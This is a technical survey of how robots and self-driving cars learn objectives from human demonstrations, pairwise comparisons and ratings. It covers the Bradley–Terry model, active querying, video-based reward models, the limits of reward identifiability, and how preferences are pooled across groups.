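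Baidu's engineers used a related method to tune the planner of their Apollo system. They trained a reward to score a human's trajectory above randomly generated ones, using more than 1,000 hours of expert driving (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018, *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*). Cars with the tuned reward covered over 25,000 miles on the road. This shows that the method was practical but not that it beats hand tuning, because the engineers compared the tuned reward with another learned reward and not with a hand-tuned one.

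### A road test in Las Vegas

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Motional compared planners on public roads, with a safety driver ready to take over. One planner searched for the best sequence of speed changes under a hand-written reward for comfort, speed, safety and distance. The others used a network that scores candidate trajectories by how human they look. The team trained it on 1,360 hours of human driving with a version of the maximum-entropy method.

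| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per uncomfortable moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with hand-written reward | 116 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Learned scorer, preset candidates | 64 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| The same, with a rule-based safety filter | 88 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned scorer, candidates from the search | 268 | 17.9 | 2.4 |

The learned scorer did worst on safety when it had to choose from preset candidate trajectories. Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the candidates, most of which sped up or slowed down too much for the situation. Poor candidates had limited PDM-Closed in the same way.

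The fairest test of the learned scorer compares the two planners that used the search. The hand-written reward guided the search in both, but in one the learned scorer then chose from 100 of the resulting trajectories. That planner drove more than twice as far between takeovers. However, each planner's figure is based on about 15 takeovers, and the safety drivers sometimes took over when no collision would have followed. The cars also only had to keep their lane and control their speed. In simulation the two planners were much closer, with frontal collisions in 4% of runs for the search alone and 3% for the search with the learned scorer.

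### Learned scoring in recent systems

In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) writes that Aurora's self-driving trucks propose many possible behaviours, rank them and follow the best, many times per second. Aurora learns the ranking mainly from expert driving. Bagnell names the core techniques as the maximum-entropy method and LEARCH, which Bagnell helped to develop for Crusher. Motional describes a similar generator and ranker as central to its next planner. Neither company's account compares the learned ranking with a hand-tuned one.

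Planners that work directly from sensor data typically also generate candidates, score each one and return the best, according to Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. The scores don't always come from demonstrations, though. According to *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), early scorers learned to prefer the candidate closest to the human's path, and later ones also learned to predict the scores that hand-written rules would give. The paper's own scorer uses no human driving.

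Customers' cars supply a newer kind of demonstration, in which a driver takes over from the software. Like the recordings from Crusher, these are imperfect, because drivers sometimes take over too late or when nothing is wrong. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (*Improving While Deployed*, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. They created alternatives to each recording by starting the driver's correction earlier, in half-second steps, and by varying the software's plans. They then trained a scorer to favour trajectories close to human or trouble-free driving and penalise what the car did in the six seconds before a takeover. If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recording, it replaced the recording as the example for the driving network to imitate.

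In simulations built from real scenes, this raised the success rate from 70.9% to 81.6% and also did better than correcting the trajectories with predefined costs. Imitating the raw recordings reached 75.3%. The scorer never runs in the car, so here the learned objective improves the training data instead of choosing the car's behaviour.

### What people still decide

Even when a robot learns the weights, designers still set other parts of the objective. Rosbach and colleagues had an expert set the discount factor as well as the features. Fan and colleagues' program learned how much each moment of a trajectory counts, but they chose the measurements that entered the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues' network built its own features, but only from three quantities per patch of ground: average height, variation in height, and whether the sensors had measured the patch. In *TreeIRL*, designers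 chose how to measure a candidate's closeness to the human's path and multiplied the weight on speed errors by five.

People also choose the demonstrations, which can miss situations the robot needs to handle. The drivers in Milton Keynes mostly kept to the middle of the path, so the learned costs were blurred around obstacles. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adding artificial collisions as examples of what not to do. Aurora faces the same problem with vehicles driving the wrong way on a motorway. Few expert drivers have encountered one, and those who have may have reacted badly, so Bagnell's team writes rules for such cases by hand.

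## How does a robot learn an objective from comparisons and ratings?

People can often judge behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Almost anyone can watch two simulated responses to a wrong-way driver and say which is better, though few could demonstrate how to avoid the driver. Even everyday tasks can be hard to demonstrate on a robot arm, because most people lack the skill to steer seven joints from a keyboard. *Preference learning* infers an objective from people's judgments, usually by having a person watch two trajectories and pick one. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, chose this format over numerical scores because people find scores harder to give.

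### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

Another reason to ask people instead of watching them is that they may not want what they demonstrate. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode as passengers through four situations from the course, each in four driving styles: their own, a cautious one, an aggressive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out wobbly steering.

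Basu and colleagues scored every style for caution, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a more cautious style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one situation. Yet in each situation, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, while 46 to 67% failed to identify which style was actually closest. So a program could recover a driver's weights perfectly and still produce a car that the same person finds too aggressive as a passenger.

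The study was small, most of the students were under 25, and the simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the acceleration. The difference was statistically clear in only two of the four situations. In a third, where a slowing car forced a lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than the other styles they were shown, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. One of them complained that a car had left too much room, without realising it was a replay of their own drive.

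Other evidence is mixed on whether people want a car to drive as they do. *Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles* cites studies in which people preferred a car that drove like them, and one in which they preferred a defensive style. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems even though it changed lanes quite differently from them. It seems unsafe to assume that people want either their own style or a more cautious one, and comparisons are a way to find out.

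### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations with only two paths in the sum. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(A)) turns it into 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is R(A) − R(B).

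| Reward gap in favour of A | Chance that the person picks A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99% |

The model therefore allows for mistakes, mostly when the two options have similar rewards, though real people can also err in ways it doesn't account for. The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

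Training means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The program minimises

loss = −Σ log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the current reward function puts the chosen trajectory ahead by 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it puts the rejected one ahead by 1, the comparison adds 1.31. The method works for the weights of a weighted sum and for a neural network that gives each step a reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short film clips and could also call two clips equally good, which the program counted as half a vote for each.

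The rover's untested field, with 2 m of bush and a detour of 14 m, shows how much evidence one answer provides about w. The reward here is minus the cost. The owners should pick the straight path with a probability of 69% if w is 1.6, and 14% if w is 2.9. Suppose they watch both paths in simulation, so that nobody has to drive across the field, and pick the detour. That answer is about 2.8 times as likely at a weight of 2.9 as at 1.6, so it favours the higher weight but doesn't prove it.

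### Choosing what to ask

An answer to an either-or question gives at most one bit of information, enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A robot that asks questions at random may therefore need many answers. In *active learning*, the robot keeps a list of plausible sets of weights, each with a probability, and uses this list to choose its next question. After each answer, it multiplies each set's probability by the chance of that answer under those weights, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

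The question whose answer is hardest to predict can be uninformative. A method called volume removal chooses questions roughly this way, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that showing the person the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under that method. The answer is completely unpredictable, and the robot learns nothing from it. The paper also describes a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A naive program would split the range in half and ask whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which the passenger would struggle to answer.

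Their remedy is to choose the question with the highest *information gain*:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

Suppose the rover considers weights of 1.6 and 2.9 equally likely. All figures below are in bits.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same path twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
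| 10 m of grass and 2 m of bush, or 14 m of grass | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 50 m of grass and 10 m of bush, or 70 m of grass | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The last two questions are about the same trade-off, and in both, the two options score equally at w = 2. But on the longer route the better option leads by a wide margin, so the owners will rarely choose wrongly, and one answer is nearly enough to show which weight is right.

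Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer in all three tasks, and in the simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. With the information-gain method, if each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, the robot stops when no remaining question is useful enough to outweigh it. *APReL* (2021), a software library for preference learning, includes several other rules for choosing questions. One is designed to find the best behaviour directly, without estimating every weight precisely.

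Hejna and Sadigh argue that choosing questions carefully saves few answers in practice compared with asking random ones, and that the simple weighted sums these methods rely on can't express complicated tasks. A neural network can, but it needs far more comparisons. An earlier method called PEBBLE used 25,000 to learn to open a drawer, and a program gave the answers because that is too many to ask of a person. Hejna and Sadigh first trained their reward network on ten related tasks and then adapted it to each new one, which cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 20. They still chose their questions, picking pairs for which several copies of the network predicted different answers.

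### One demonstration, then questions

A demonstration contains more information than a single comparison but is often clumsy, which suggests using demonstrations for a first estimate and comparisons to refine it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, DemPref. It starts with all weights equally likely, adjusts these probabilities using the demonstration, and then asks the person to make comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that, when questions are chosen to maximise information gain, asking them after the demonstration yields at least as much information as asking them before, because the questions can take the demonstration into account.

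Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref on simulated people whose true weights they knew. One demonstration and ten questions gave as good an estimate of those weights as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. More demonstrations didn't always help. With the arm, three gave worse results than one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and several poor ones led the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

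Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration and 15 questions from the robot. They judged the results in layouts different from the one used for teaching, and significantly more of them preferred the robot that had asked questions. Some robots that learned from demonstrations alone never reached for the target, because the program had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. This did no harm until the obstacle was moved closer in a test layout.

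This suggests that comparisons generalise better, though Palan and colleagues say they did not test this rigorously. Many participants struggled to control the arm with a keyboard, so better controls might have narrowed the gap. Participants also didn't find DemPref any easier to use, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

### Reward models that watch video

The methods so far require people to give at least some new answers for every task. In 2026, two groups released *reward models* meant to work on tasks they were never trained on. Both take a video of a robot and an instruction such as "open the drawer", and return a score. Both are adapted from Qwen3-VL, a freely available model that handles images and text.

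| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 45,072 scored episodes | Over 1 million trajectories |
| Source of failures | Real ones, changed instructions, shortened videos | Real ones, mismatched instructions, rewound videos |
| Output | One score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode | Progress and success at each frame, and which of two videos is better |

The main difficulty is that a reward model has to recognise failure, but most recorded robot data shows success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used videos of successful attempts to create examples of failure and partial success. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to putting the pepper on a shelf, which makes it a partial success, or to cleaning the pot, which makes it a failure. They also cut successful videos short. An automatic check then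 discarded examples whose score didn't fit. They added real attempts, good and bad, that people had scored. Without the constructed examples, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two new tasks. They compared the model with a person's verdicts and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics.

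| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task, 10 successes to 2, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the person's lead over RoboReward, 15 to 10, could be.

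A single score at the end tells a robot little about where it went wrong. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, therefore trained their model to estimate progress at every frame. For a successful demonstration the label is simply the share of the video that has passed, so halfway through counts as 0.5. Failed attempts have no such natural label, since a robot may get close and then drop the object. For these the model learns from comparisons, of three kinds:

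1. A better and a worse attempt at the same task.
2. Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them.
3. A demonstration, and a version in which part of it plays backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

No person has to judge these pairs, because the way each pair was made determines which video is labelled as better. This makes it practical to label a million trajectories, but the labels can be wrong when the assumptions behind them fail. A demonstrator who pauses is still labelled as making progress, and a video of someone stirring a pot looks much the same in reverse, so there is little reason to prefer either version.

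Training on comparisons helped. Liang and colleagues had versions of the model rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.31 for a model trained on progress alone, 0.54 when they added comparisons, and 0.64 when they also added failed attempts.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train a real arm that started with a 20% success rate. The arm reached 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it improved from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. But the test probably favoured Robometer, because Liang and colleagues used the smaller version of RoboReward and used it both to score attempts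 and to decide when they had succeeded. Lee and colleagues had designed RoboReward to score finished episodes.

A reward model can also help train a policy by imitation, without trial and error. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to search unlabelled recordings for good examples of a task. Policies that imitated those examples succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies that imitated examples chosen by the best rival method. But Robometer processes only a sample of the frames, so it can miss an important event in a long task. It also receives no force data, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

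### Rated driving plans

People can also score trajectories directly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each situation, a program proposes a range of five-second trajectories. Trained raters pick three, at least one of which must be good, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and subtract 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can subtract more if a trajectory has several faults.

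The *rater feedback score* extends these ratings to a new plan. It compares the plan with each rated trajectory after three and five seconds:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance between the plan and the rated trajectory, divided by the distance allowed. A car travelling at 11 m/s or more may be up to 1 m off to the side after three seconds and 1.8 m after five, with four times as much leeway forwards and backwards. A plan inside those limits gets the full rating. Suppose that at both times a plan is 1.5 m to the side of a trajectory rated 10, and far from the other two rated trajectories. After three seconds d is 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. After five seconds the plan is within the limit and scores 10. The average is 6.6. Any average below 4 counts as 4.

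Unlike a measure of distance to the recorded drive, such a score can reward a plan that differs from what the recorded driver did, as long as raters approved of something similar. The two measures agreed only loosely among 19 entries to Waymo's public ranking. Xu and colleagues also report that Poutine, which used the rater feedback score as its training reward, reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used distance to the recorded drive, reached 7.56. The two systems also differed in training data and prompts, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published methods, including one at 7.84 and another at 7.86.

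People give the ratings, but the rules they follow are a hand-written objective, with trade-offs that someone had to choose. A trajectory whose only fault is a near miss loses 2 points and scores 8. A safe trajectory that brakes needlessly and hesitates also scores 8, unless the rater subtracts extra points. Larger differences are lost at the minimum score of 4, which goes to both a plan that drives into a crowd and a sensible manoeuvre that resembles none of the three rated trajectories.

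## What can human behaviour and choices not tell the robot?

More demonstrations or answers from people make a learned objective more precise, but no amount of this data can settle some questions. A robot might predict everything a driver would do in familiar conditions and still be unable to infer the driver's reasons, which matter when conditions change.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest example is again the all-zero reward, under which anything the driver does is optimal. No recording can rule this reward out if the robot assumes that drivers are perfectly rational. Assuming instead that drivers only tend to choose the better path lets the robot rule it out from a recording, because a driver with a zero reward would choose at random. But infinitely many other rewards may still fit the same behaviour, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*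 (2025) notes.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which reward functions lead to the same behaviour in two standard models, where people make mistakes but favour better actions. In both models, such functions can differ in only two ways. One is potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses that cancel out over a run. The other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

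Suppose the rover can cross a ditch on a plank or go round it for a score of 4. It slips off the plank 10% of the time in dry weather and 30% of the time in rain.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 10 | 0 |
| Slips into the ditch | −40 | 50 |
| Average in dry weather | 5 | 5 |
| Average in rain | −5 | 15 |

A driver with either reward would favour the plank by the same margin in dry weather, so dry-weather recordings can't distinguish the two rewards. In rain, a robot with reward A would go round, while a robot with reward B would take the plank because it might slip.

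This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that in both models the learned reward then ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, provided the model of the person is right. If the robot instead assumes a perfectly rational person, the learned reward still ranks the right policies highest but can rank the others wrongly, which matters if the robot can't carry out the best ones.

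There is no such guarantee once the chances of different outcomes change, even slightly. Adding 9,000 to the reward for slipping and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for crossing safely leaves the average reward unchanged in dry weather, when the chance of slipping is 10%. If that chance rises to 10.1%, the same adjustments add 10 to the average, enough to reverse many decisions. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Shaping bonuses that cancel at 0.9 no longer cancel at 0.89, and a state with a potential of 1,000 then adds up to 10 to the return each time the robot enters it.

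These are worst cases. A program designed to keep weights small is unlikely to assign a reward of 9,000 to falling into a ditch. The result means that when a learned reward works in a new place, the designers' assumptions are part of the reason, along with the recordings.

Demonstrations in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Let a be the reward for crossing safely and b the reward for slipping. If the driver's choices show that the plank is worth 5 in dry weather and −5 in rain, then

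0.9a + 0.1b = 5

0.7a + 0.3b = −5

and only a = 10 and b = −40 satisfy both. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two environments can be enough if they behave differently enough. Slipping rates of 10% and 10.1% would be a poor choice, because a small error in either estimate would change the answer enormously. The paper gives methods for choosing which environments to demonstrate in, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. This makes sense when it is cheaper to wet a plank than to hire an expert for another day.

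### The same behaviour from opposite wants

So far the robot has known how people turn what they want into what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), dropped this assumption. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A person has a reward R and a way of turning rewards into behaviour, p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R).
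2. The robot observes only the policy. To make its task as easy as possible, suppose that it knows what the person would do in every state.
3. Any reward can explain any policy, given a suitable p. For example, p could be a fixed habit that ignores the reward altogether.
4. Reversing both parts changes nothing. Let −p be the way of planning that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.
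5. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs.
6. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one, because they need little more than a description of the policy itself.

Here are four explanations of an expert's drives with the rover.

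| What the driver wants | How the driver plans | What a robot with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To arrive soon and undamaged | Well, with some mistakes | Take good paths |
| To arrive late and damaged | Badly, with the same mistakes reversed | Wreck the rover |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything |
| To do whatever the driver in fact does | Perfectly | Copy the driver, mistakes included |

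All four predict the same driving in dry weather, in rain and everywhere else, so a second environment is no use here.

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the work, proves that without some assumption about how people plan, the robot always risks at least half of the largest possible loss. Take the reward with the biggest gap between the best and worst policies, and suppose that the best scores 100 and the worst 0. If the robot's policy scores 50 or less, the robot loses at least 50 when that reward is the true one. If the policy scores more than 50, the robot loses more than 50 when the reversed reward is the true one.

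Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute, since they follow almost directly from the definitions. The steps about simplicity are less secure because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this wouldn't be a reasonable language, but they concede that nobody has settled what a reasonable one is.

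They also conjecture step 6, on the grounds that a sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of p would have to give the strength of this effect for each product and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### Are a few assumptions about people enough?

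Mindermann and Armstrong hope that they are. Each absurd explanation of the driver's behaviour is easy to exclude. Assuming that experts get more of what they want than they would by driving at random rules out the reversed explanation and the zero reward. Assuming that the reward depends only on features such as metres of bush generally rules out the reward for doing whatever the driver does. Methods for learning from demonstrations already make very similar assumptions, which is why they don't produce robots that try to wreck themselves.

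It is harder to tell a preference from a mistake. Crusher's engineers treated driving close to trees as an error. They may well have been right, but a driver who liked to pass at that distance would have produced the same recordings. More recordings can't settle the question, because they would fit both explanations equally well.

Other evidence can help, but only with a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a contestant in a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, blushes and looks at the floor. People understand that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. A program could infer this only if its designers had programmed it to treat embarrassment as evidence of failure. They would also have to prevent it from concluding that the aim is to avoid embarrassment, because it could then achieve that aim by keeping people out of spelling bees.

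People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Still, a robot that crosses fields needs a much smaller theory of human error than one that has to understand a person's whole life. For the field robot, the theorem is mainly a reason to state the assumptions about people and ask what happens if they are wrong.

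### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

One common assumption concerns how people compare two short clips of a robot. The usual form of the Bradley–Terry model takes people to add up the rewards in each clip and favour the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall *regret*. When the outcome of each action is certain,

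regret = best return available at the start − (reward during the clip + best return available at the end)

In one example, car A speeds towards a brick wall, and its clip ends just before the crash. Car B is about to crash when its clip starts, but it escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Best return available at the start | 0 | −5 |
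| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Best return available at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

People who add up rewards would pick car A about 99% of the time. People who judge by regret would almost always pick car B, as most people probably would. If a program assumes that people who pick car B were adding up rewards, it will infer that they like scraping walls.

The two models agree about two complete runs from the same starting point if chance plays no part in the outcomes. The rover's owners were comparing complete routes, so their answers mean the same thing under both models.

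Knox and colleagues tested the models with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Fifty people learned the rules and made 1,812 comparisons. Regret predicted their choices better than summed rewards did, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed rewards, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically assigned a probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively, to the choice a person actually made.

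The difference between the models mattered most when there were few answers. With about 180 or more, rewards learned under either model led to nearly optimal deliveries. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model led to them more often. The test favoured the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help it. Without those answers, rewards learned under that model led to worse deliveries than moving the van at random.

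Part of the trouble was that the same answers can fit rewards that lead to opposite behaviour. If two clips have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which total is higher, so the answers can't be used to tell whether a step is worth −1 or +1. But a van that gets −1 per step hurries to its destination, while one that gets +1 stays away to keep collecting reward. Comparing clips by regret avoids this problem, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the best policies.

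Regret also has drawbacks. People have to recognise a good decision when they see one, and the program has to re-estimate the best available return whenever it revises the reward, which is slow. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed rewards remain attractive because they are simpler. It explores influencing people to answer as the program assumes, rather than changing the assumption to fit people.

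*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what a program learns if people judge behaviour by regret but the program assumes they judge it by total reward. The program learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats this number as a reward. In the same environment this can be harmless, because the best action still scores highest. But if the program learned to penalise a left turn because the road was closed, it will still penalise that turn after the road reopens.

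### How much damage does a wrong model do?

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose an expert drives the rover over 10 m of grass and through 2 m of bush, and the map shows a detour over 12 m of grass. The robot concludes that 10 + 2w ≤ 12, so w, the penalty for a metre of bush, is at most 1. But if a locked gate blocked the detour, the robot can't infer anything about w from the drive, and w could be 5. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied errors of this kind and found that some do little harm. In the most extreme case, though, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst available option and shifts its beliefs strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

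*Human irrationality* (2021) compared programs that were given the way simulated people were irrational with programs that always assumed occasional random mistakes. In small artificial worlds and a driving task, wrongly assuming random mistakes made rewards much harder to infer than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead, so it walked to a nearby reward and missed a bigger one further away. The program that assumed random mistakes inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good. When a program was given the kind of irrationality, the irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour would have.

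Theorists disagree about how much errors in a model of human behaviour distort the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if it is designed to do so. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model of people guarantees a smaller maximum error.

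Skalse and Abate object that this result measures error by the numerical distance between two rewards. A reward of 0.001 for taking the left fork is very close to a reward of −0.001, but the two favour opposite forks. Using a measure based on behaviour, they find that the standard models of noisy choice tolerate a wrong estimate of how noisy people are, but that even a slight error in the discount factor or in the chances of different outcomes can make the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is worrying because engineers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and much research suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor.

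But these, too, are worst cases, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. Their proof that small changes in behaviour can mislead the robot relies on rewards close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. Neither paper shows how often a robot would meet these cases.

Work from 2026 studies more specific errors:

- *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers robots that can't observe everything and have an imperfect model of how the world responds. Its bound on the error in the learned reward has one part for the limited number of comparisons and another for the imperfect model. More comparisons shrink only the first part.
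- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task, such as beginners with a robot arm. Even if their average shortfall shrinks towards zero, their behaviour may not reveal how they rank the bad options. If they make random mistakes of the standard kind, the paper can limit the error, depending on how often they visit each state. It concedes that real learners don't fit that description.
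- *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training language models, suggests trusting some answers less than others. Suppose people tend to favour whichever clip they saw last. Someone who picks the first clip has resisted the bias, so a program that discounts every answer to such a question throws away good evidence.

### Whose preferences does the average represent?

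Even one person can have conflicting preferences. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants drove on simulated country roads and rated a replay of their own driving below a more passive style. The students tested by Basu and colleagues had also preferred a more cautious style than their own. People may also want one thing for society and another for themselves. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a study that found this mismatch over whether cars should put their passengers first or save as many lives as possible.

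Different people's interests conflict more directly. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), participants judged a self-driving cart moving among pedestrians, either as passengers or as pedestrians. Passengers found it more dangerous and less appropriate when the cart asked people to make way than when it followed the crowd. Pedestrians found asking less expected, but otherwise showed no significant preference between the two. In one scenario, when the cart stopped completely, passengers felt safer than pedestrians did.

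A program that pools everyone's answers under the Bradley–Terry model treats such disagreement as noise. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, with unlimited answers, the program learns to rank the options by their *Borda count*. This voting rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

Suppose a person standing near a crossing may or may not step out. Three groups of equal size value the car's options as follows.

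| Option | Pedestrians | Regulators | Passengers | Total value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Slow to walking pace | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Keep going | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Slowing down is every group's second choice but has the highest total value. If people always pick the option they prefer, though, the program ranks stopping first, because their answers don't show that slowing down is a close second. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with the same Borda counts and the same result. The Borda rule can also err in the other direction because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, it favours compromises and can override what a majority wants.

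Mistakes would help here. If people chose as randomly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, those who valued stopping at 10 and slowing down at 9 would pick stopping only 73% of the time, which would be enough to put slowing down first.

The learned scores also don't show that stopping is worth 10 to two groups and nothing to the third. When fitted to the error-free answers, the model scores stopping about 0.47 higher than slowing down, and slowing down about 0.47 higher than keeping going. Answers from a single person with mild preferences could produce almost the same scores. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence from language tasks that disagreement often reflects ambiguity or different values, not just measurement error.

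The result also depends on who answers. If passengers gave half of the answers, and pedestrians and regulators a quarter each, every comparison would split evenly and all three options would get the same score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore argues that pooled comparisons reveal the outcome of a voting rule that depends partly on how the researchers collected the answers, rather than a neutral "human preference". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that this rule is hard to see in practice because the program has to generalise from few comparisons.

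Pooling does preserve preferences that everyone shares. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* proves that, given unlimited data, if everyone ranks one trajectory above another, the pooled reward does too. People who disagree about speed can therefore still teach a car not to hit anyone. Pooling works less well for legal rules, because a rule that only the regulators care about would count as one opinion among three.

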